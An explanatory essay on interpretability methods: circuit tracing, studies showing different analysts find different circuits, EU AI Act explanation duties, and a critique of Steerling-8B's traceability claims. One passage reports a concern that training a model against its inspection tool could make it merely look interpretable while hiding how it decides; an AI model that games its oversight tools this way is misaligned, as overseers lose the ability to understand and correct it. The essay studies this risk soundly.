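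Researchers have not yet produced full explanations for the largest models. Rai and colleagues' largest model had 8 billion parameters, and Li and Subramani's had 4 billion. Anthropic experimented on Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, but tested single intermediate concepts and did not map whole chains. Anthropic has released software for building attribution graphs, with examples on Neuronpedia. Training the transcoder takes the most computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. Lindsey and colleagues say that, once the transcoder is trained, the overall picture in a successful graph is usually clear within one or two hours, not counting the experiments to check it.

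### The Dallas prompt by other methods

One way to compare the explanation with other traces is to imagine a model that has memorised which capital goes with each city. If that model would produce the same result, the result isn't evidence for an intermediate step through Texas.

| Result on the Dallas prompt | Would the memorising model give it too? |
|---|---|
| A page about Texas has a high influence score | It could |
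| Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" changes the answer to "Sacramento" | Yes |
| A head at "is" attends mostly to "Dallas" | Yes |
| A probe or lens finds "Texas" in the activations | It could, because the names so often occur together |
| A verbaliser mentions the capital of Texas | It could |
| Replacing "Texas" with "California" in the activations changes the answer to "Sacramento" | Very unlikely |
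| Suppressing "Dallas" gives other state capitals, and suppressing "say a capital" gives words that are not capitals | Unlikely |

The swap alone is strong evidence for the intermediate step, unless it activated a pathway that the model hadn't used for the original answer. The graph also shows how "Texas" became active, how it combined with the request for a capital, and that a parallel path from "Dallas" bypassed the "Texas" step. Together, the swap and the graph support more predictions. For example, if the prompt asks for the largest city in the state containing Dallas, the "Texas" features should stay active and other features should replace the "say a capital" features.

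None of these steps uses the training data, so the explanation cannot identify the documents from which the model learned to compute the answer this way. Two models could have the same graph after learning the same facts from different pages. The explanation can still make the search for training documents more precise. An influence score for "Austin" combines the effects of everything that made the word more likely. With the graph, researchers can search separately for text from which the model could have learned that Dallas is in Texas, text from which it could have learned that Austin is the capital of Texas, and text that linked Dallas with Austin directly.

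## Whether two analysts would reach the same explanation

Two analysts who trace the same answer in the same model can find different circuits. Each circuit still gives the answer with the rest of the model switched off, but the two share hardly any connections. Both pass the usual faithfulness test, so the test can't show which circuit the model uses, or whether it uses both.

### Networks small enough to check completely

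Nobody can list every possible circuit in a language model, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could detect "first but not second" and "second but not first" separately and output 1 if either is true.

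One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.6 when one is 1 and 0.9 when both are. An analyst who counts anything above 0.3 as "on" will call it an OR gate, while one who sets the threshold at 0.8 will call it an AND gate.

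The team also started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that act like its steps under patching. Both algorithms they tested matched the network perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation. However, XOR has only four possible inputs, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the number of interpretations. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which use the same parts for a great many tasks, have fewer alternative explanations.

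### Different circuits for "Mary"

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small, using the Mary and John sentences. Their program searches for a small set of connections that can do the task when all others are set to zero, and without which the rest of the model can't do it. After finding one such circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

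The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, and both produced the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, the circuits from two searches with different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%. Over 20 runs with the penalty, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

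The circuits are more alike than these figures suggest. Of the components in either circuit, 64% were in both, which means that much of the difference is in how the components are connected. It is also doubtful that the two circuits work independently inside the model. Removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second circuit's connections in place, yet the model then chooses the right name only 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Either the 96 shared connections are essential or the rest of the model interferes with what remains of the second circuit. Chen and colleagues argue that such circuits are all active in normal operation, but a circuit that works in isolation may not be one the model relies on.

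They also found a circuit with just three connections, from the input to the first MLP, then to one attention head, then to the output, that produced the right name 86.7% of the time. The connection into the head supplies only its values, so the text can't affect where the head attends. The head therefore can't locate "Mary" the way the name-mover heads do. Wang and colleagues had already identified this head as one that lowers the logits of names it attends to. It probably lowers the logit of "John" more than that of "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a different method from the one Wang and colleagues described.

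The task may still have a common core. When the researchers barred the search from using those three connections, it found no circuit above 80% accuracy for the full task. The search succeeded only when they split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names.

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that very different circuits can be equally faithful. It assumes that each connection adds a fixed amount to the logits, so a circuit's effect is the sum of these amounts. Suppose every circuit uses 10 of 20 connections, which allows 184,756 circuits. If their effects on a logit difference all lie between −10 and 10, and we sort the circuits by effect into 200 boxes of width 0.1, at least one box must hold more than 900 circuits with nearly the same effect. If a box holds enough circuits, some of them must have few connections in common.

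The proof works only if there are many more circuits than boxes, and every extra prompt multiplies the number of boxes. The proof's simplified version of GPT-2 small has 156 removable parts, which allow fewer than 10⁴⁷ circuits. With 200 boxes per prompt, 21 prompts require more than 10⁴⁸ boxes, which is too many for the proof to work. The counting also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and the proof assumes that they agree with the full model. The experiments are therefore much better evidence than the proof.

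### Every subset of a neuron group

Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a *Lion King* riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such a change requires. The 32-billion-parameter model was too large for Yavuz's hardware, so the experiments used new groups of 12 neurons in models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and provide no evidence about Goodfire's 18.

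A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. For the question "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", Yavuz patched in the neurons' values from a run on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Across three models, this kind of patching made the model prefer the intermediate name, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

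The whole group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that worked had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the preferred answer. Two analysts could therefore name entirely different neurons and each have a successful experiment to support their claim. Such pairs were more common when the model only weakly preferred the right answer (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13 otherwise), though Yavuz chose the cutoff for a weak preference after seeing some of the data. There may also be alternatives outside the 12 candidates.

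Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that the choice of intervention can change an analyst's conclusion. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut a model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. An analyst who zeroed the neurons would call the group important, while one who used values from other questions would find no evidence that it carried information about the city.

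### How much the settings change the conclusion

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured this kind of disagreement across seven choices an analyst has to make when looking for a circuit: how to score connections, how to remove them, which contrasting prompts to use, how to measure success, where to set the size threshold, how to word the prompts and which prompts to sample. Mahale took the options for each choice from published software and fixed the plan before running the main experiment. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, all tested on GPT-2 small with the Mary and John task. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them, so the results cover the other 7,561.

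A program turned each circuit into a standard statement about its size and which layers it mostly used. The flip rate is the chance that two combinations of settings lead to different statements. For example, if five of ten analysts say "early layers", three say "late" and two say "middle", 14 of the 45 possible pairs agree and the flip rate is 69%. The flip rate in Mahale's experiment was 73.2%, and the median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) described a large circuit mostly in early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) described a small circuit mostly in late layers. Mahale says these two statements contradict each other.

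Two analysts may not reach the same explanation, because the circuits differed greatly in size. A third of them had 10 connections and over a quarter had 10,000. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 overlaps with it by only 0.1%, and the small circuit could be in late layers while most of the large one is in early layers. One analyst could then correctly report a circuit in late layers and the other a circuit mostly in early layers, and someone who read only one report would get a very different idea of how the model works from someone who read the other.

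Mahale's controls separate much of this out:

| Comparison | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All circuits, full statement | 73.2% |
| Same measure of success | 59.4% |
| Same size, layers only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits, same size, layers only | 38.2% |

The choice of success measure affected the flip rate most, and fixing any other setting left the rate at 70% or more. The sample of prompts made almost no difference. At equal size, the discovered circuits were more stable than random ones, so the method does find something about the model, but more than a quarter of pairs still disagreed about which part of the model is responsible. I expect analysts to find that figure more useful than the headline 73.2%, most of which disappears once size is fixed.

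Mahale also checked whether the circuits got the same sentences right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, barely more than if their errors were unrelated. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable. However, accuracy was as low as 51% at the smallest sizes, where guessing would give 50%. Circuits that can hardly do the task will disagree about individual sentences regardless of the model's mechanism.

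These results all come from one small model and one task, and over half of the surviving circuits came from a single measure of success. Mahale plans to repeat the analysis on another small model, Pythia-160m.

Li and Subramani found a similar problem in larger models. The circuits that two automatic search methods produced for the same task overlapped by only 23%, while the circuits that one of those methods produced for different tasks overlapped by 56%. The choice of method could therefore affect the resulting circuit more than the task does.

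They also measured consistency, the share of the circuit for one example that recurs in at least half of a task's examples, and specificity, how much more a task suffers from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's. These are median consistency and average specificity for one search method:

| Parts of the circuit | Consistency | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
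| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Two analysts who use that method on heads and MLPs will probably agree, but partly because many of the same components turn up for any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs.

### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Two circuits with different connections can carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* using a copying task, in which a model sees "A B C D", some other words and "A B C" again, and has to continue with "D". They used words from four frequency ranges, plus a mixture, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

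In the largest model, most of the difference between circuits for different word-frequency ranges came from the search itself. Circuits for different ranges overlapped by 37% on average, and circuits from repeated searches on the same range overlapped by only 39%. Adding connections found for only one range improved accuracy on the other ranges by 81% to 97% as much as on that range. In all but the smallest model, the connections found for at least three of the five word sets recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. This is good evidence that rare and common words share one mechanism, with some interchangeable connections around it.

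The team also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers in which a cue at the start of the prompt determined whether to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pair. In the six models where ablation confirmed that the two tasks used different components, circuits for the two tasks overlapped by 21%, against 79% for repeated searches on the same task. Connections specific to one task did not help with the other.

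Two of their other results are weaker than they look. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. The circuits were about 88% to 96% accurate, so they would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The researchers also swapped activations between prompts from different frequency ranges, and the same four models gave the answer belonging to the inserted activation at least 94% of the time. But the swap worked best in the last layer in two of the models and two layers earlier in the others. At those layers the activation already nearly determines the answer, so the swap reveals little about how the model reached it.

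Bayat Makou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues reach different conclusions partly because their searches had different aims. Chen and colleagues looked for circuits that differed as much as possible while still passing their tests. Bayat Makou and colleagues examined the differences that arise when a search doesn't aim to produce them, and found that they mattered little. Neither result rules out the other. Two analysts who find different circuits should repeat their searches, see which connections recur, and test each circuit on the other analyst's prompts before deciding that they have found different mechanisms.

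### What the EU AI Act asks for

Disagreement between analysts matters more when a company has to file an explanation with a regulator or give one to a customer. The EU's AI Act imposes such duties for high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. In the text as amended in July 2026, which Mahale quotes, Annex IV requires technical documentation to cover "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and to assess the technical measures needed to help people interpret the outputs. Article 86 gives people subject to certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

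*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The postponement covers the documentation in Annex IV, but it may not settle when the right in Article 86 begins to apply, because that article is in a separate chapter of the Act.

None of the quoted wording mentions circuits or requires an account of a network's internal computation. In Annex IV, the "general logic" is part of the design specifications, which a developer can describe without examining any activations. Under Article 86, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that an automated score led to the refusal and that missed payments lowered that score most. Changing the payment history and rerunning the system would test that explanation. Telling the applicant that the system mostly uses its early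 layers would not help them. Mahale calls research on mechanisms the obvious source of evidence for the documentation. The wording does not seem to require such research, though a court could interpret "meaningful" more strictly.

Mahale proposes that a provider that does file a circuit should list every defensible combination of settings, run them all, and file the most common statement only if it accounts for a large enough share of the results. The lowest threshold Mahale considered was 80%, and the most common statement for GPT-2 accounted for 41%.

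This would stop a provider from choosing the settings that give the most convenient explanation. But a statement can pass because it is uninformative. In Mahale's experiment, every circuit with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, and so did random circuits of that size. A filing should therefore also report how often random circuits produce the statement it relies on.

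## The claim that every Steerling-8B output can be traced

All the methods so far work out where an answer came from after the model has been built. The start-up Guide Labs instead designed a model for tracing. It announced the 8-billion-parameter language model in *Steerling-8B* (23 February 2026), saying that any token the model generates can be traced to the prompt, to concepts people can understand and to its training data.

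Guide Labs has worded the last of these claims strongly. Its announcement refers to the training data that "drove the output", and its *Interpretable Intelligence* advertises "full training data traceability". In *Can You See What's Inside?*, Morishige, an outside developer, took Guide Labs to be claiming that every output token can be traced back to training data and concepts. The August 2026 technical paper by Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs makes narrower claims and describes how each trace works.

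### What the developers guarantee

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, with respect to a particular kind of trace, if its training ensures five things:

- **Nativeness:** the items in the trace take part in computing the answer.
- **Agreement:** the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how the answer's logit changes when someone alters those items.
- **Validity:** the model has met that kind of alteration in training.
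- **Interpretation:** each item's label accurately describes what it encodes.
- **Coverage:** the items account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the trace reports the rest.

A trace could meet the first three conditions and still mislead people, because those conditions concern cause and effect, not the labels. The definition also covers only the traces that the developers specify. Madsen and colleagues say that the definition is not a claim about every neuron or attention head, and that they do not claim people can understand the entire model.

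### From the answer to the prompt

Steerling is a diffusion language model. In training, it learns to predict randomly chosen tokens that have been replaced with a special mask token. To write an answer, it starts with a block of 64 masks and fills them in, not necessarily from left to right.

Masks appeared in Steerling's inputs throughout its training, so a masked word is a familiar input. This helps with removal tests, which can otherwise leave a model with unnatural text.

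The input trace uses integrated gradients, a method from 2017. A gradient at the actual prompt measures only the effect of a tiny change, so the method averages gradients along a path from the mask's vector to the word's vector:

score = (word's vector − mask's vector) · average gradient of the answer's logit along the path

Suppose a single number represents the word, with 0 for the mask and 1 for "Dallas". The logit for "Austin" rises by 2 as the number goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. The gradient at "Dallas" is therefore 0, from which a reader could wrongly conclude that the word has no effect. The gradient averages 4 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its overall average is 2. The score is 1 × 2 = 2, which equals the amount the logit would fall if the mask replaced "Dallas".

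The formula in the paper changes one word at a time, along a path between a mask and the word itself. With enough steps along the path, each score should match the effect of masking that word, and an analyst can check this with one extra run. In the more usual version of integrated gradients, all the words change together. The scores then add up to the total change, but one word's score can differ from the effect of masking it alone. The model's training included masks and words but no blends of the two, so only the two ends of the path match what it was trained on, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as familiar to the model from training.

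This trace can establish dependence, the third of the four grades of claim, for one answer to one prompt. Like single removals in general, it can understate the influence of repeated information, so if the prompt mentions Dallas twice, both mentions may score near zero. The published example scores only the words of the prompt, but a generated word can also depend on words the model has already filled in, including words to its right. None of the paper's four interpretability metrics tests the input scores.

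### An exact sum of concepts

The second trace comes from a concept bottleneck, a design that Koh and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2020. Such a classifier first predicts named concepts, such as "complaint" and "refund request", then computes its label from those predictions alone.

Steerling has a looser version between its last layer and its output. It splits the final vector into three parts:

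final vector = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known concepts are 33,732 labelled topics and styles. Each has its own vector, which the model multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1. Another 101,196 concepts work the same way but have no labels in training. The remainder is whatever these two groups of concepts don't account for. The output step is linear, so every logit splits into the same three parts.

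Suppose the logit for "Austin" is 6.0, with 2.5 from known concepts, 3.0 from unknown concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. The sum is exact, but only 42% of it comes from concepts that had names in training. Someone could label the unknown concepts later, but those labels would need the same checks as labels for sparse autoencoder features.

The exact sum also doesn't show that the labels or concept vectors are meaningful. Steerling calculates the remainder by subtracting the other two parts from the final vector, so the three parts would still add up if somebody shuffled all the labels or replaced the concept vectors with random ones. The error nodes in Anthropic's attribution graphs guarantee a match with the original model in a similar way.

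The more informative question is how large each part is. Madsen and colleagues measure the share of the concepts like this, ignoring plus and minus signs:

concept share = (known + unknown) / (known + unknown + remainder)

In the example, that is 5.5/6.0, or 92%. For Steerling, the average was 85.1% after the main training run, 87.6% after a second stage and 89.3% after instruction tuning. The February announcement gave a figure of over 84%. These figures all count known and unknown concepts together, so a reader can't tell how much of a typical prediction comes from named concepts.

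Ignoring the signs can also hide whether the known concepts counted for or against the answer. If they contributed −2, the unknown concepts 7.5 and the remainder 0.5, the logit would still be 6.0 and the concept share would be 95%, even though the known concepts lowered the logit.

The February announcement also reports that removing the remainder had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which is better evidence that the concepts carry most of the useful signal. However, a smaller model that the team trained without a remainder did clearly worse, with accuracy on one benchmark levelling off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the ordinary version. Its concept share was 100% because it had no remainder, so a high share doesn't show that the concepts are good.

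Credit is also hard to divide if known and unknown concepts carry the same information. If a known concept and an unknown one both represent Texas, for example, the amount credited to the known one is partly arbitrary. The team's measure of this overlap, where lower is better, rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction tuning.

The phrase "any token" also needs qualifying, because the training labels mostly apply to whole passages, averaging about 110 tokens, and don't mark which tokens express the concept. The training program uses the tokens' activations to calculate the probability that the concept appears at least once in the passage. Three tokens with activations of 0.5 give 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, and so does one token at 0.875 with the others at zero. The labels alone don't determine which pattern is right. A later stage added about 400 million individually labeled tokens, but Madsen and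 colleagues still report concept scores summed over a passage.

### Whether the labels fit

To build the list of concepts, the team had a language model write tags for 44 million passages. They then grouped about 14 million different tags into concepts and had a language model name each group. The model could give a meaningless group a plausible name, so the team also tested the names on people.

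Nine people saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept, without seeing the concept's name. Across 100 concepts, they found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and called 27% borderline and 17% incoherent. In a second round, on 34 concepts, people rated how well various names fitted the words, without knowing who had written the names. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. Names taken from similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 and 2.08.

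This is good evidence that the names usually suit the groups, but the groups existed before Steerling did. To test the model itself, the team took the tokens that each concept's vector promotes most and had a language model rate how well they matched the label. The average rating after instruction tuning was 3.81 out of 5, where 4 meant that most tokens fitted and 3 meant that a significant number were off-topic.

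Guide Labs also reports that Steerling detects known concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2%, meaning a passage with the concept outscores one without it about 96% of the time. This supports a claim of presence, because the final vector must contain information about those topics. However, the reference labels for the main training data were noisy. Another model produced them, and a language-model judge rated the relevance of that model's labels on held-out passages at 2.94 out of 5 on average.

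A concept can also carry more information than its label describes, which researchers call leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that encodes gender too. An activation of 0.7 might mean women's sport and 0.9 men's sport. The label would then be incomplete, even though the concept's contribution to the logit would be exactly right.

In a short LessWrong post titled *Steerling-8B*, the user simulus raised a related objection. Guide Labs trained the concept activations to match labels, which simulus compared to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tool people use to inspect it. The risk is that the model learns to look interpretable while the attributed concepts have no effect on its decisions. Simulus asked interpretability researchers for their views and reported no tests.

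The developers' main defence against leakage is to replace some of the model's own activations with the labels during training, so that the output step can't rely on extra information in them. When a smaller model phased this out early, its abilities were unaffected, but its rating for matching tokens to labels stayed near 2.6 instead of reaching about 3.7. Concepts therefore do seem to be under pressure to drift from their labels. Steerling-8B stopped using the replacements in its second stage of training, and its rating did not fall. That is encouraging, but the rating only measures which tokens a concept promotes, so it would not detect the difference between 0.7 and 0.9 in the "sports" example. Training a probe to predict gender from the activations of supposedly unrelated concepts would be a more direct test.

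### What happens before the last step

As simulus also pointed out, the concepts come in only just before the output. They still affect the answer, so the objection goes too far on that point. If an analyst lowers one activation and holds everything else fixed, the logits change exactly as the sum predicts. The remainder must stay fixed because recalculating it would put back whatever the analyst had removed. However, this experiment tests only the final addition.

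By the time Steerling has computed its concepts, the earlier layers have done nearly all the computation. Suppose it completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin" and the trace lists "Texas geography". A model that had memorised the pair could produce the same list, because text about Austin is usually about Texas, so the list is not evidence of how the model reached its answer. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that it is, since their guarantee does not cover the layers that computed the concepts. Guide Labs has released the model's parameters, so outside researchers could patch activations in those layers to find out more.

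The steering experiments test more of the model because they add a concept's vector to several layers before the bottleneck. A language model then rates the resulting text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expresses the concept and on how well it reads. The scores are averages over randomly chosen concepts.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
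| After main training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| After main training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| After second stage, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering clearly works, although it produced worse writing than describing the concept in the prompt. But after the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active in the bottleneck, however strongly the team steered toward them. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of such interventions in the main run, so in the second stage they trained the model to respond to them. The later scores therefore partly measure how well the model learned to respond to steering. They show that a concept's vector can change what the model writes, but not that an ordinary answer depended on that concept.

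Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports the more striking result that control through concepts cut the rate of harmful responses from 80% to 29%. One of the two techniques copies the concept activations from the sentence "I cannot help with that" into the response to a harmful prompt. This may be a useful safeguard, but it is close to patching the vector after the last layer, which always determines the answer, so it reveals very little about why the model originally gave the harmful response.

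### From the answer to the training data

The third trace is similarity retrieval. Steerling's developers divided its training data into about 11 billion passages and stored a vector for each. To trace a passage of an answer, the software searches for the training passages with the closest vectors. It traces whole passages of the answer, not individual tokens.

Madsen and colleagues title their explanation "Similarity not causation" and say that they do not claim to measure training influence. Because the passages come from the training data, a match shows that the model was trained on text resembling the answer, but not that the answer depended on that text. Guide Labs' March post nevertheless claims such dependence when it describes the method as tracing an answer to "specific training documents that shaped it".

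The examples in that post show how loose the matches can be. One generated sentence begins a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. The passages shown for it include one about disproving statements by counterexample, and none mentions the square root of 2. These may well be the closest passages in the index, but nothing suggests that the model learned the proof from them.

The search may not even depend much on Steerling. Madsen and colleagues argue that retrieval is meaningful if the similarity scores reflect the model's own representation, which is guaranteed when the same encoder is used for both prediction and retrieval. But a different, much smaller model produced the stored vectors. The software averages Steerling's internal vectors over the passage, then uses a small network to convert the average into an estimate of the vector that the other model would give the same text.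 If this conversion were perfect, an analyst could get the same search results by giving the text directly to the other model, whether Steerling, ChatGPT or a person wrote it.

The paper reports that the index returned the right passage among its top ten for 96.8% of test queries. The team made those queries from passages already in the index, so the figure measures how well the compressed index finds a passage when given that passage's own vector, rather than how often tracing succeeds.

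To support the stronger claim, Guide Labs would need influence scores or retraining. Madsen and colleagues say that the curvature calculation for classical influence functions is intractable at their scale. Chang and colleagues did use an approximation to score a full pretraining corpus for another 8-billion-parameter model, but Steerling's training data contains about 30 times as many passages as that corpus had examples.
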